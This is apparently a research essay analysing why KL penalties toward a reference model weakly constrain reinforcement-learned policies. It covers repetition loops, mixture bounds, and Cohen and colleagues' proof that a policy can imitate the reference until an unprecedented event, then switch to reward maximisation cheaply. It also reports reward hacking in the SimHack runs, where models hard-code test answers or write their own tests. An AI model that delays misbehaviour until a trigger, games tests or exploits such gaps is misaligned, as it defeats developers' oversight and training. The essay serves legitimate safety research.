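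Partial repetition can also make a token more likely. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random sentence fixed and replaced all the others at each repeat. The probability of the second fixed token rose from about zero to 0.4 when the two were adjacent and to 0.2 when they were apart, and the effect was stronger in larger models. They traced this effect to the training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. The models seem to have extended this rule from words to whole sentences, though it doesn't hold for sentences in human writing.

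Training can reverse the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences with a loss that favored halving the probability at each repeat. Afterwards, all three measures fell quickly as the repeats accumulated, and the model predicted ordinary text slightly better than before. With this model as the reference, each repeat in a loop would incur a larger KL penalty than the last. But the fine-tuning covered only repetition, and a policy could open with many other kinds of strange text.

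### Errors that persist and errors that don't

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then edited the history to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, and larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

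*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for reasoning. Across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent, and the new attempts contained errors with a similar structure. This happened even when the model had successfully checked the earlier attempts. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model that works through a sum step by step is unlikely to reuse the method that produced an earlier wrong total.

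In other experiments, models often recovered. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of a correct chain of reasoning, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. The model corrected the error in 26.9 percent of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45.3 percent. The error carried through to the final answer in the remaining 27.8 percent.

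In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), inserted errors lowered success rates by an average of 78.1 percent for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7 percent for most larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 recovered much better than the other models.

If the reference model often recovers, a policy has to diverge from it to stay in the odd context, but the extra divergence can be small. If the 27.8 percent rate above held for every question, a policy that always carried the error through to the answer would need only about 1.3 nats of extra divergence. The reference model would have to recover 99.9 percent of the time to raise this to 6.9 nats.

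### Reasoning models that loop

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same text until they run out of tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times. The table shows how often the models looped when they always chose the most probable next token.

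| Model | Parameters (billions) | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 1.5 | 76% |
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 7 | 49% |
| Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 32 | 37% |
| Llama, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 8 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, trained on QwQ's outputs | 1.5 | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, trained on QwQ's outputs | 7 | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 | 4% |

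Looping became less common with more random token sampling. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the one model family that allowed a comparison, where the looping rate was 43 percent without it and 45 percent with it.

Within a model family, larger models loop less, although Yan and colleagues found that they reinforce repeated patterns more strongly. Both can be true if larger models seldom begin a loop but readily continue one. Pipis and colleagues mainly attribute the start of loops to imperfect learning. When the next useful step is hard to predict, the model spreads its probability over many candidates, and an easy step such as restating the problem becomes the most likely. A policy under a KL penalty can start the loop itself and accept the penalty on the first unlikely tokens. A low rate of looping in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about the size of the penalty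 for continuing a loop.

One of their checks resembles a KL penalty because it put one model's text into another model's context. The smallest OpenThinker3 model was stuck repeating the same few sums, and the researchers had QwQ continue from that point. When QwQ always chose its most probable token, all five continuations fell into the same loop. When QwQ continued from an earlier point in the same response, before most of the repetition, it found OpenThinker3's mistake and reached the correct answer all five times.

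Of 50 continuations sampled from QwQ's unmodified probabilities at the later point, 42 made progress within 2,000 tokens. This recovery rate is fairly good, but it gives limited protection. If the true rate of making no progress is 8 in 50, a policy could avoid making progress for all 2,000 tokens with a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats.

### One looping example in a thousand

The same study shows how little training data can produce this behavior. Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters from scratch on walks through small graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a root, and five paths run from the root to five end points, one of which is the goal. At every node, the walks in the training data step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The correct path out of the root is hard to learn, so the model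 spreads the 0.7 over all five paths, and jumping back becomes the most probable single move.

The researchers then changed the training data so that one walk in 1,000 only went back and forth between the start and the root. This made no noticeable difference to the model's predictions early in a walk. At the first visit to the root, the probability of jumping back was still around 0.3. But this probability rose with each further visit and approached 1 in most of the 4,000 test walks. Without the looping examples, it stayed roughly constant or drifted downward.

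With slightly random sampling, the change also raised the average number of returns from the root to the start, from 6.2 to 33.5 per walk, and cut the share of walks that reached the goal from 19.8 to 10.0 percent.

An ideal Bayesian predictor would show a similar rise. The odds of a looping walk begin at about 1 to 1,000. A trip from the start to the root and back has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and 1 in a looping walk, so each trip multiplies those odds by nearly 5. The predicted probability of jumping back rises from 0.30 at the first visit to the root to 0.39 at the fourth, 0.60 at the fifth and 0.99 at the eighth.

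Suppose this ideal predictor were the reference model and a policy always looped. Without the looping examples, each round trip would add 1.56 nats to the KL divergence, so 100 trips would add 156. With them, the mixture bound limits the total to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the policy loops.

A trained network only approximates this. In a second version of the task, normal walks chose a path at random at each visit to the root, while looping examples kept taking the same wrong path. The researchers needed 1 percent of the examples to loop to produce the effect. The average probability of the path a walk had taken most often then rose from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. A context switch can use a rare kind of text from the training data only if the network has learned to recognize and continue it.

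### Overconfident clones

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) reports the opposite problem in simulated robots. A robot's action is a set of continuous numbers, and the reference model is usually a neural network that takes the current state and predicts a mean and a variance for each number. Developers train this network to imitate a few expert demonstrations, then use a KL penalty toward it to speed up reinforcement learning. Rudner and colleagues found that the predicted variance collapsed toward zero in states far from the demonstrations, so the network was most confident where it had no data.

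For a single number, the KL divergence is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the reference model. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.5. If σ₀ is 1, the divergence is 1.9 nats per step. If σ₀ is 0.1 it is 12.5 nats, and if σ₀ is 0.01 it is about 1,300.

The gradients grow in the same way, and in the experiments training became unstable or stalled. Using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance increases away from its data, solved the problem, but setting a minimum variance didn't. Rudner and colleagues compared reference models with the same means but different variances on a task where a robot hand opens a door. Policies trained with variances from neural networks succeeded at most 20 percent of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance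 succeeded nearly every time.

A huge penalty in unfamiliar states slows learning, and I don't think it reliably protects against context switches either. The penalty is still small for actions near the reference model's mean, and in an unfamiliar state no data supports that mean. If the policy reaches a state where this arbitrary action happens to earn reward, it can take the action with almost no penalty. Language models in a repetition loop are overconfident in a similar way. They give nearly all their probability to another repeat, so the penalty is small for repeating and large for stopping.

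The Gaussian process avoids the false confidence. Its good calibration helps a robot learn, but it also means that a wide range of actions incur only a small KL penalty in unfamiliar states. Cohen and colleagues object to Bayesian imitators for the same reason. In a novel situation, such an imitator must give meaningful probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out.

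### Which reference models make odd contexts cheap

Memory is probably the most important property. The reference models for robots predict from the current state alone, so a policy's earlier actions can't serve as evidence about who is acting. Even with the widest variance in the example above, the divergence is 1.9 nats at every step, or about 1,900 nats over 1,000 steps. A language model predicts from everything in its context, including the policy's earlier tokens, so the divergence at each later token can fall almost to zero.

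The training data also affects the KL penalty for strange behavior, but removing strange text from it raises the penalty slowly. For an ideal predictor, removing 99.9 percent of a persistent kind of odd document raises the mixture bound by only 6.9 nats. Even removing all such documents might not stop the model from predicting more of the same, because the models that Yan and colleagues tested learned to continue repeated strings of random tokens, which their training data is very unlikely to have contained.

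A reference model that tends to return to normal raises the KL penalty for staying in an odd context, as long as that tendency doesn't fade as the odd text gets longer. If the model has a 10 percent chance of returning at every sentence, a policy that never returns adds about 105 nats over 1,000 sentences. Repetition removes this protection in models with ordinary training, because each repeat makes a return less likely. Fine-tuning like that of Xu and colleagues restores it for repeated sentences, but a general defense would need the same tendency in every odd context a policy could find.

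## The proof that a Bayesian imitator leaves room for non-human behavior

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal Bayesian imitator with unlimited computing power leaves room for a policy to behave in ways the demonstrator never would. Better imitation may therefore not be enough to fix a reference model that readily continues strange text.

Their Proposition 1 shows that a demonstrator and a policy can both be arbitrarily close to the reference model while the policy is infinitely far from the demonstrator. Ordinary distances don't behave like this, since two towns within a mile of a third are always within two miles of each other.

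More imitation training makes non-human behavior less likely, but by less than one might hope. Suppose the reference model is a Bayesian mixture, and one of its hypotheses, with prior weight w, describes the demonstrator exactly. By the mixture bound, the total KL(demonstrator ‖ reference) over all the demonstrations is then at most ln(1/w) nats. Each step where the reference model gives probability α to actions the demonstrator would never take there adds at least α nats to this total. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a similar limit on the probability that a mixture gives to any event that never happens.

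For example, if w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and there are a trillion steps of demonstrations, the average α is below 0.0000007, which is very close imitation. But at a step where α is 0.0000007, a policy can make such an action certain with a divergence of only about 14 nats. The limit also applies only to histories that the demonstrator produced, and a trained policy will produce others.

### Programs as hypotheses

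Cohen and colleagues' main result, Theorem 1, concerns a reference model that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The model is a Bayesian mixture over all the computer programs that could generate predictions. A program of length ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ).

The description length of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical string of a million coin flips has a K of about a million. For a rule or function, K is the length of the shortest program that computes it. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats.

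In the theorem, one Solomonoff predictor forecasts the demonstrator's actions and serves as the reference model. A second one forecasts observations, and the policy uses those forecasts to predict which actions will earn reward. "Reward" in the theorem therefore means expected reward according to the second predictor.

### A twin for every hypothesis

In this theory, an event is any kind of situation that a program can recognize from the history, such as "a message dated 2031 has arrived". An event is unprecedented if it happens now and never happened earlier in the history, which includes the demonstrations. Cohen and Hutter had already used events like these to define novelty in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

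Suppose the reference model learned from transcripts of customer-service staff, the reward is a satisfaction score, and the event E is the arrival of the first message dated 2031. Take any program s in the mixture, such as the one that best describes the staff. The proof constructs a second program that runs s until a message dated 2031 arrives. After that, the second program searches for actions with nearly the highest expected satisfaction score and takes them.

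The twin is only slightly longer than the original:

length(twin) < length(s) + K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d

Here U is the reward function, u is a number that determines when the search stops, and d is the length of the instructions that join the parts. The sum of the last four terms, n, is the same for every s, so each twin starts with more than 2^(−n) times the weight of its original.

A program and its twin assign the same probability to everything until the first message dated 2031 arrives. Until then, Bayes' rule multiplies both their weights by the same factor at every step, so the ratio between the weights stays the same no matter how many transcripts the reference model has seen.

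The weights of all the original programs sum to 1, so the twins together hold a share of more than 2^(−n) when E happens. From then on they all make the same predictions, because they all run the same search. Let π* be the policy that this search produces. For any sequence of actions a after the event,

reference(a) > 2^(−n) · π*(a)

Taking logarithms and averaging over what π* does gives

KL(π* ‖ reference) < n · ln 2 nats

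This is the mixture bound again, with all the twins together replacing the single hypothesis ν. If n were 50, the policy could pursue reward for an hour or a decade with a total divergence of less than 34.7 nats. The length of the episode matters only because the description of the reward function has to include it, and doubling the length adds about one bit to that description.

The 2024 preprint gives a looser bound, n divided by log 2. With natural logarithms this is about 1.44n, roughly twice the 0.69n that the proof supports. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but it matters to anyone calculating with the formula.

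In the worked example with the actions a and b, each ordinary a was evidence against the odd mode, so it raised the penalty for a later switch. But ordinary behavior before E is not evidence against a twin, because the twin predicted that behavior as well as the original did.

### Waiting for the event

In the worked example, the policy's own unlikely actions changed what the reference model predicted. The event in Theorem 1 can happen without any action by the policy, like the start of a new year. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the reward doesn't require urgent action, a policy can copy the reference model until an unprecedented event occurs and then start to optimize. By the chain rule, the copying adds nothing to the divergence, so the whole KL budget is still available when the event occurs.

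The policy still incurs a penalty at first. When E happens, the twins' share may be as small as 2^(−n), so the policy's first departures are unlikely under the reference model. As the policy keeps acting as the twins predict, their share grows toward 1 and the penalty on later actions disappears. The policy did not have to do anything strange to make E happen. If it had, for example by writing a sentence that nobody has written before, the divergence of those actions would add to the penalty.

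A policy of this kind has to switch soon after E. If it keeps copying the reference model for long, those ordinary actions count as evidence against the twins, and it may have to wait for another such event before switching. Before E, no test of its behavior could distinguish it from the reference model, and its measured divergence would be exactly zero.

### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

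Demonstrations do help if they come after the event. If trusted staff spend a week answering messages dated 2031, the twins that switch at the first such message lose almost all their weight. But this doesn't affect twins that switch at other events, so the designers would need demonstrations after each of those events too.

An event that has already happened many times can also serve as a trigger. Ebtekar and Cohen show that a program can recognize the j-th occurrence of E with about K(E) + K(j) bits, and that K(j) is at most about log₂ j + 2 log₂ log₂ j, up to a constant. Twins can therefore behave normally the first 999 times E occurs and switch at the thousandth. By this formula, waiting for the thousandth occurrence adds about 17 bits to their length, or 11.5 nats to the bound. Precedents do provide protection, but it grows roughly with the logarithm of their number.

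The simplest trigger is the step number. Each step occurs only once, so "This is step 1,000,000" describes an unprecedented event. By the same formula, describing the step takes at most about 29 bits at step one million and 51 bits at step one trillion. A million times more data therefore raises this part of the bound by about 22 bits, or 15 nats. The model of changing sources by Genewein and colleagues has a similar logarithmic increase.

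Some step numbers are much easier to describe than others near them. Most numbers close to a trillion need about 40 bits, while a trillion itself can be described as a one followed by 12 zeros. Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues uses this fact. It states that, as t increases, the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come after time t grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log t and log log t.

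The proposition doesn't limit how long the wait can be. After step one trillion, the next number with an equally short description may be ten trillion, which is too late to help a policy in a single conversation. In practice, the important events would be other kinds of novelty, such as a new product, a new type of file or the first conversation in some language. Simple novelties like these seem common in a changing world, but the proof doesn't show how common they are.

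The number of moments that are easy to single out is also limited. Ebtekar and Cohen consider a program made of random bits that reads the history and may halt at some point. The probabilities of halting at each moment sum to less than 1, so fewer than 1,000 moments in any history can have a probability above one in 1,000. By the same reasoning, for at least half of the first million moments, any event that singles out the moment adds at least 13 nats to the bound, apart from a constant. A policy with a small budget therefore has good reason to wait for a simple event.

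Progress is slow only for predictions about the distant future. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a Solomonoff predictor's confidence that something will *never* happen can rise more slowly than any computable function, while its confidence about the near future typically rises much earlier. The reference model in the example may soon assign a probability near 1 to the staff behaving normally tomorrow, but it still assigns a much lower probability to their doing so in every new situation they ever meet. A policy that waits for a new situation before behaving abnormally can therefore incur a smaller KL penalty.

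### How many bits the policy needs

The theorem is of little use for a given KL budget unless n is small enough to fit within it. In their experiment with a language model, Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats, or about 14 and 29 bits. Ordinary text takes 8 bits per character, so 29 bits is less than four characters. A program that recognizes an event, defines a reward and searches for good actions is unlikely to fit in so little space, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing at these budgets.

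The argument is stronger for long episodes. The 1,000 nats that can build up over a long reasoning trace equal 1,443 bits, or about 180 characters. A program of that length can do a fair amount in a compact programming language.

One term in n looks alarming at first. A program can only approximate the expected reward of a plan from below, getting closer the longer it computes, so the twin needs a threshold at which to stop searching. It also can't compute the probability of the history so far, by which it would have to divide to obtain a true expectation. The threshold is therefore

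u = v · ξ(history)

where v is the expected reward to exceed and ξ(history) is the probability that the mixture gave in advance to the observations so far. After a long history this is an extremely small number with a great many digits, and writing out all of them would make K(u) huge.

Any v slightly below the maximum will do, so u can be rounded. If u is a power of two, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, only the exponent has to be described, which takes about 29 bits for an exponent of a million and 51 for a trillion. Rounding to a power of two could lose up to half of the achievable reward, but about seven more binary digits bring the loss below 1 percent. The term therefore adds roughly 25 to 40 nats, plus a constant. This is small compared with the divergence of a long episode, though it could exceed a 20-nat budget by itself.

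The reward function is a bigger problem. If the reward is the number of tests some code passes, a description of the reward includes the tests, and 1,000 characters of test code take 8,000 bits, or about 5,500 nats. A learned reward model with seven billion 16-bit parameters takes 112 billion bits to write out, and the bound is useless with a K(U) that large.

These figures overstate the difficulty, because the twin can read the history. If the tests are in the prompt, the twin needs only an instruction to look there. The proof also works for any computable policy, with that policy's description length in place of K(U) + K(u). A behavior that earns a high reward may be much simpler than the reward function. For example, a reward model with billions of parameters might give its highest score to a stock phrase, and "always reply with this phrase" is a very short program.

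This weakens one of the paper's premises, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because "maximize this reward" is a short instruction. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't verify it. The language model in the experiment learned to stay silent, which is simple for reasons unrelated to being optimal. For today's language models, the more plausible version of the premise is that some simple behavior usually scores well.

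### Why the twins barely affect a pure imitator

Hypotheses as contrived as "human until 2031, then a reward maximizer" may seem odd to worry about, and two of the paper's authors, Cohen and Hutter, give a reason not to take them seriously in a different setting. Their *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) responds to Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Krueger argues that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity, trained to imitate human decisions, should end up containing an approximate planning process, because planning is how people reach decisions. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so the imitator may learn the first and do something catastrophic.

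Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain its whole dataset. No human has ever behaved optimally by first taking control of the world to ensure success, so the data count heavily against the hypothesis that people are optimal planners. A model could instead predict human actions in most contexts and optimal actions in a few special ones, but Cohen and Hutter call such a model "curiously cumbersome".

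Every twin in Theorem 1 is a model of this cumbersome kind. The two arguments are still consistent, because they concern different uses of the same small probability. If the exception takes 50 extra bits, an imitator that samples from its own predictions will follow the twins about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But a policy trained on reward can follow them every time with a divergence of about 35 nats.

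Even if imitation alone is probably safe, adding a reward may make an agent more capable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes a related kind of agent whose main advantage over an imitator is that it could significantly outperform the human it learns from. Developers train language models on reward largely to get the same advantage.

### What a real reference model can predict

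The proof assumes a reference model that keeps every short program under consideration, with a weight that depends on its length. A trained neural network is not guaranteed to do this. The imitation loss barely depends on whether the network gives a non-human action a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻³⁰, since the action never occurs in the data. The network's predictions after an unprecedented event depend on how it generalizes, so the real penalty could be larger or smaller than the theorem's limit.

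There is some reason to expect large networks to resemble Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and Cohen cite several studies which suggest that such networks are also biased toward simple explanations. The small network in the graph experiment by Pipis and colleagues also learned to continue a rare pattern, but it had seen examples of that pattern, whereas a twin's switch appears in no examples.

Computing power seems to me a more serious difficulty. Solomonoff induction penalizes programs for their length but not their running time. A twin can therefore search through an enormous number of plans before each action, and the reference model will still predict the result. A real language model does a limited amount of computation per token. If the policy finds a plan that the reference model could not have found, each surprising step adds to the divergence, whatever context the policy has created.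 In chess, a reference model that plays at an amateur level can't predict a grandmaster's moves, even if it assigns probability 1 to the player being a grandmaster.

The behaviors that add almost no KL penalty after a context switch should therefore be ones the reference model can itself compute. These include silence, repetition and stock phrases, but not ingenious new strategies. This limitation weakens as reference models improve, so the theorem probably applies better to future systems than to current ones.

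Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so Cohen and colleagues constrain their policy's KL divergence from a computable approximation of the ideal predictor. Their theorem shows that this constraint becomes weak as the approximation and the optimizer both approach infinite computing power, but it gives no result for any particular amount of computing power. They call the unrealistic algorithm the main limitation of their negative results, and write that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

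They also argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should cause concern about machine-learning systems as they become more careful. This is a good reason to doubt that better prediction alone will fix the problem, but a weaker reason to expect any particular penalty in a real system.

### Whether a high reward is bad

Theorem 1 holds for every computable reward function, including a perfect one. If nearly maximal reward means a correct, computer-checked proof, the room for non-human behavior may be harmless or even useful. The result is worrying only if we also assume that policies with very high reward tend to be bad.

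This premise is plausible for learned rewards. Cohen and colleagues stress that a reward that only rarely departs from its designers' goals can still lead to very bad outcomes, because optimization steers toward the exceptions. The problem is worse because their theorem concerns novel situations, where, as Ebtekar and Cohen observe, a reward signal may also no longer match what its designers intended. If so, the KL penalty offers the least protection where the reward most needs correcting.

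But the policy in the theorem is only one of many that incur a small KL penalty. Following any other simple rule after E, such as stopping work and calling a supervisor, incurs an equally small penalty if its description is equally short. The penalty doesn't favor harmful behavior over harmless behavior of the same complexity. The reward determines which one the agent adopts, so the theorem is less of a concern for a designer who can reward the right response to unfamiliar situations.

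### Existence and discovery

Nobody has calculated the constant d. It depends on the programming language that defines the prior, and in an awkward language, joining a trigger to an existing program could take hundreds of bits. Because d is the same for every event, reward and history, it makes almost no difference to the average divergence per step over a long enough episode, but with a budget of tens of nats, it could determine whether the theorem applies.

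The theorem also proves only that a policy with a small KL divergence exists. This is enough for the optimizer that Cohen and colleagues define, because its expected reward approaches the best that any policy within the KL budget can achieve. If the budget exceeds n · ln 2 nats when E happens, the optimizer eventually gets at least about as much reward as a policy that follows the twins. It may do so in some other way, but the KL constraint will have barely reduced its reward. A language model trained by gradient steps on sampled episodes has no such guarantee, because training can reinforce a sequence of unlikely actions only after the model has sampled it.

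## When an optimizer will make the switch

Even when training samples a context switch, the extra reward has to outweigh the KL penalty. For a given KL coefficient, this tradeoff has an exact solution.

### The best policy under a KL coefficient

Write r(y) for the total reward of an episode y. The policy that maximizes E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference) is

π\*(y) = reference(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

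where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, take the reference model's probability for each episode, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale. To check that no other policy does better, substitute this formula into the divergence from π\*:

KL(policy ‖ π\*) = KL(policy ‖ reference) − E[r]/β + ln Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states:

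E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference) = β · ln Z − β · KL(policy ‖ π\*)

The term β · ln Z is the same for every policy, and the last divergence is zero only when the policy equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum. If an environment responds at random, the policy can't choose the responses, so the formula applies to each action separately, with expected future reward minus future penalties in place of r.

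Now divide the episodes into those that contain a context switch, S, and ordinary ones, O. If every episode in S earns r_S and every episode in O earns r_O, then Z cancels and the odds are

π\*(S) / π\*(O) = [ reference(S) / reference(O) ] · exp( (r_S − r_O)/β )

Switched episodes are in the majority once their reward advantage, r_S − r_O, exceeds β · ln[reference(O)/reference(S)]. If the switch is rare under the reference model, reference(O) is close to 1, so this threshold is almost exactly β times the switch's negative log-probability in nats.

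The exponential makes the change abrupt when β is small. If β is 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that weak regularization tends to put most of the optimum's probability on a single high-reward region, regardless of the training algorithm.

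The formula also gives the probability of an opening s:

π\*(s) = reference(s) · E[ exp(r/β) | s ] / Z

The average here is over the reference model's own continuations of s, so an opening gains probability only if the reference model's continuations of it tend to earn more reward than usual.

### Why longer episodes favor the switch

In the worked example, an agent does a or b at each step, and the reference model has an odd mode with a weight of 0.0001 that nearly always does b. Suppose each b adds 0.01 of extra reward and β is 0.1. Doing b for n steps adds about 9.2 + 0.01n nats of KL, which lowers the objective by 0.92 + 0.001n, while the extra reward raises it by 0.01n. The gain exceeds the penalty after about 102 steps.

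If the reference model had only the normal mode, each b would add 4.6 nats. The agent would lose 0.46 to the penalty and gain 0.01 in reward at every step, so always doing b would never be worthwhile. The best policy would raise the probability of b only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

| Steps | Net gain from always doing b | Net gain with only the normal mode | Share of the best policy's episodes in the odd mode |
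|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.83 | −4.5 | 0.03% |
| 50 | −0.47 | −22.5 | 1.3% |
| 100 | −0.02 | −45 | 64% |
| 150 | 0.43 | −68 | 99.6% |
| 500 | 3.58 | −225 | nearly 100% |

As episodes lengthen from 50 to 150 steps, the best policy goes from almost never switching to almost always switching. It switches half the time at 94 steps, slightly before the length at which always doing b breaks even, because it also does a occasionally, as the odd mode would. A developer who tested only short episodes would see little sign of the switch.

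If g is the extra reward per step, the switch pays when

n > β · (entry cost) / (g − β · residual cost)

and it never pays if g is less than β times the residual cost. In the example, a β of 1 would be enough to prevent the switch at any length. It would also prevent most useful learning, since each nat of divergence would then have to earn as much reward as 100 b's.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* defends the penalty with a related argument. It proves that if a policy collapses its reasoning to make its answers agree, its KL penalty grows at least linearly with the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the policy deviates from the reference model by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions. This assumption holds in the example with only the normal mode. But if the reference model starts to predict the collapsed text after seeing some of it, as models do with repeated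 sentences, the deviations shrink and the assumption fails.

The advantage of long episodes also depends on how the reward arrives. Many language models get one score between 0 and 1 per response, regardless of length. The extra reward then doesn't grow with length, so a longer response doesn't help offset the KL penalty for entering the odd mode. A longer response still makes switching more attractive than behaving the same way without a switch. With β at 0.05, gaining a full point of reward offsets up to 20 nats, which is enough for four b's without the odd mode or more than 1,000 with it.

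When β is 0.001, one point of reward offsets 1,000 nats, enough for a policy to write 217 b's without any switch. With a coefficient this small, a policy can often behave strangely in a short response whatever the context, so context switches matter most when the coefficient is intermediate or the responses are long.

A policy under a KL budget gains nothing by staying below the limit. Suppose the budget is 10 nats and the episode lasts 5,000 steps. Without the odd mode, the policy does best by spreading its divergence evenly across the steps, which raises the expected number of b's from 50 to about 84. With the odd mode, the policy can enter it and then imitate it exactly, which adds at most 9.2 nats of divergence and gives about 4,950 b's.

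### Finding the switch

In on-policy training, a policy learns only from episodes it has sampled itself. At the start of training, it is normally a copy of the reference model, so the switch's probability under the reference model determines both the KL penalty for making the switch and how often it is sampled by chance. A switch with a penalty of 9.2 nats initially appears in about one episode in 10,000, and one with a penalty of 20 nats in about one in 485 million.

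Whether these odds are long depends on the size of the training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs that trained small models to solve programming problems, with more than 19.3 million responses in total, or about 59,000 per run. If the policy's probabilities stayed fixed, a run of this size would sample a one-in-10,000 switch about six times, but would have only a 6 percent chance of sampling a one-in-a-million switch at all. Limited exploration therefore gives some protection against switches above about 11 nats, even if a generous KL budget would allow them, but larger runs weaken this protection.

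Without a switch, strange behavior is much harder to find through exploration. In the example, the untrained policy does b for 100 consecutive steps about once in 27,000 episodes. If it had only the normal mode, it would do so once in 10²⁰⁰ episodes.

The *SimHack* runs are useful evidence about how training picks up rare behavior, although they don't isolate context switches. *SimHack* studies reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the intended task. In one setting, the model could write its own test function and have the grader run it. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to test cases shown in the prompt. Deng and colleagues measured the first training step at which at least half the responses were hacks.

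The initial rate of hacking did not determine when a policy reached this step. Some policies that hacked more at the start took substantially longer, and repeated runs of the same training recipe reached it at different times. Generating more responses per prompt could make it happen earlier, which fits the idea that more attempts make a rare hack easier to find. In the hard-coding setting, ordinary wrong programs that passed the visible tests were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

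The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain how a few lucky samples can have such an effect. It scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so it pushes hard toward a rare success. If one response out of 16 succeeds and the rest fail equally, the successful one gets a normalized score of about 3.9, compared with 1 if half of them succeed.

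Training can also find a switch in stages if the partial steps earn reward. In a 500-step version of the example, an untrained policy earns about 0.06 more on average in episodes that start with b than in those that start with a. Only 0.01 of this comes from the first b itself, and most of the rest comes from the 1 percent of these episodes that are in the odd mode. The KL penalty doesn't oppose the first small increase in the probability of b, because the gradient of the divergence is zero while the policy still equals the reference model. Raising the KL budget gradually, as Cohen and colleagues did in their experiment with a simulated teacher, also gives a policy time to learn from partial departures. Training couldn't proceed in stages like this if the reward came only after a long and exact opening.

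If a capable model can work out how an episode will be scored, it can choose a useful opening deliberately and may not need to find one by luck or in stages. Its reasoning also adds to the divergence, but a few plausible sentences of it can make the opening much more likely under the reference model. The chance of producing the opening at random is then a poor guide to how soon training will find it.

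### The nearest solution

Even without a KL penalty, on-policy training has some tendency to keep a model close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a simulated robot task. They gave the reinforcement learner a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. It learned the new tasks while losing much less of the model's earlier abilities than supervised training did.

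They attribute this to a smaller divergence from the original model. To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that learned from the model's own samples reached the same performance with much less divergence than the two that used fixed data. Also learning from wrong answers made little difference.

Rejection sampling means sampling from a model and discarding every failure. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that always succeed, the resulting one is closest to the original model in KL divergence. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training with a success-or-failure reward converges to the successful policy nearest to its starting point. As β goes to zero, the reward-tilted optimum for an unrestricted policy approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces.

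Discarding the failures leaves the relative probabilities of the successes unchanged, so the result depends on how often the original model succeeds in each way. Suppose it solves a task in the ordinary way 5 percent of the time and through a context switch 0.01 percent of the time. The nearest successful policy then switches in 0.2 percent of episodes. On a harder task, where the ordinary solution appears once in a million attempts and the context switch still succeeds 0.01 percent of the time, it switches in 99 percent of episodes.

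Under RL's Razor, a switch is therefore less likely when an ordinary solution is nearer, and more likely when the switch is the nearest way to succeed. This makes hard tasks riskier. Deng and colleagues saw something similar: hacking started earlier when they ordered training problems from easy to difficult than it did with many other orders. They suggest that the later problems produced few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

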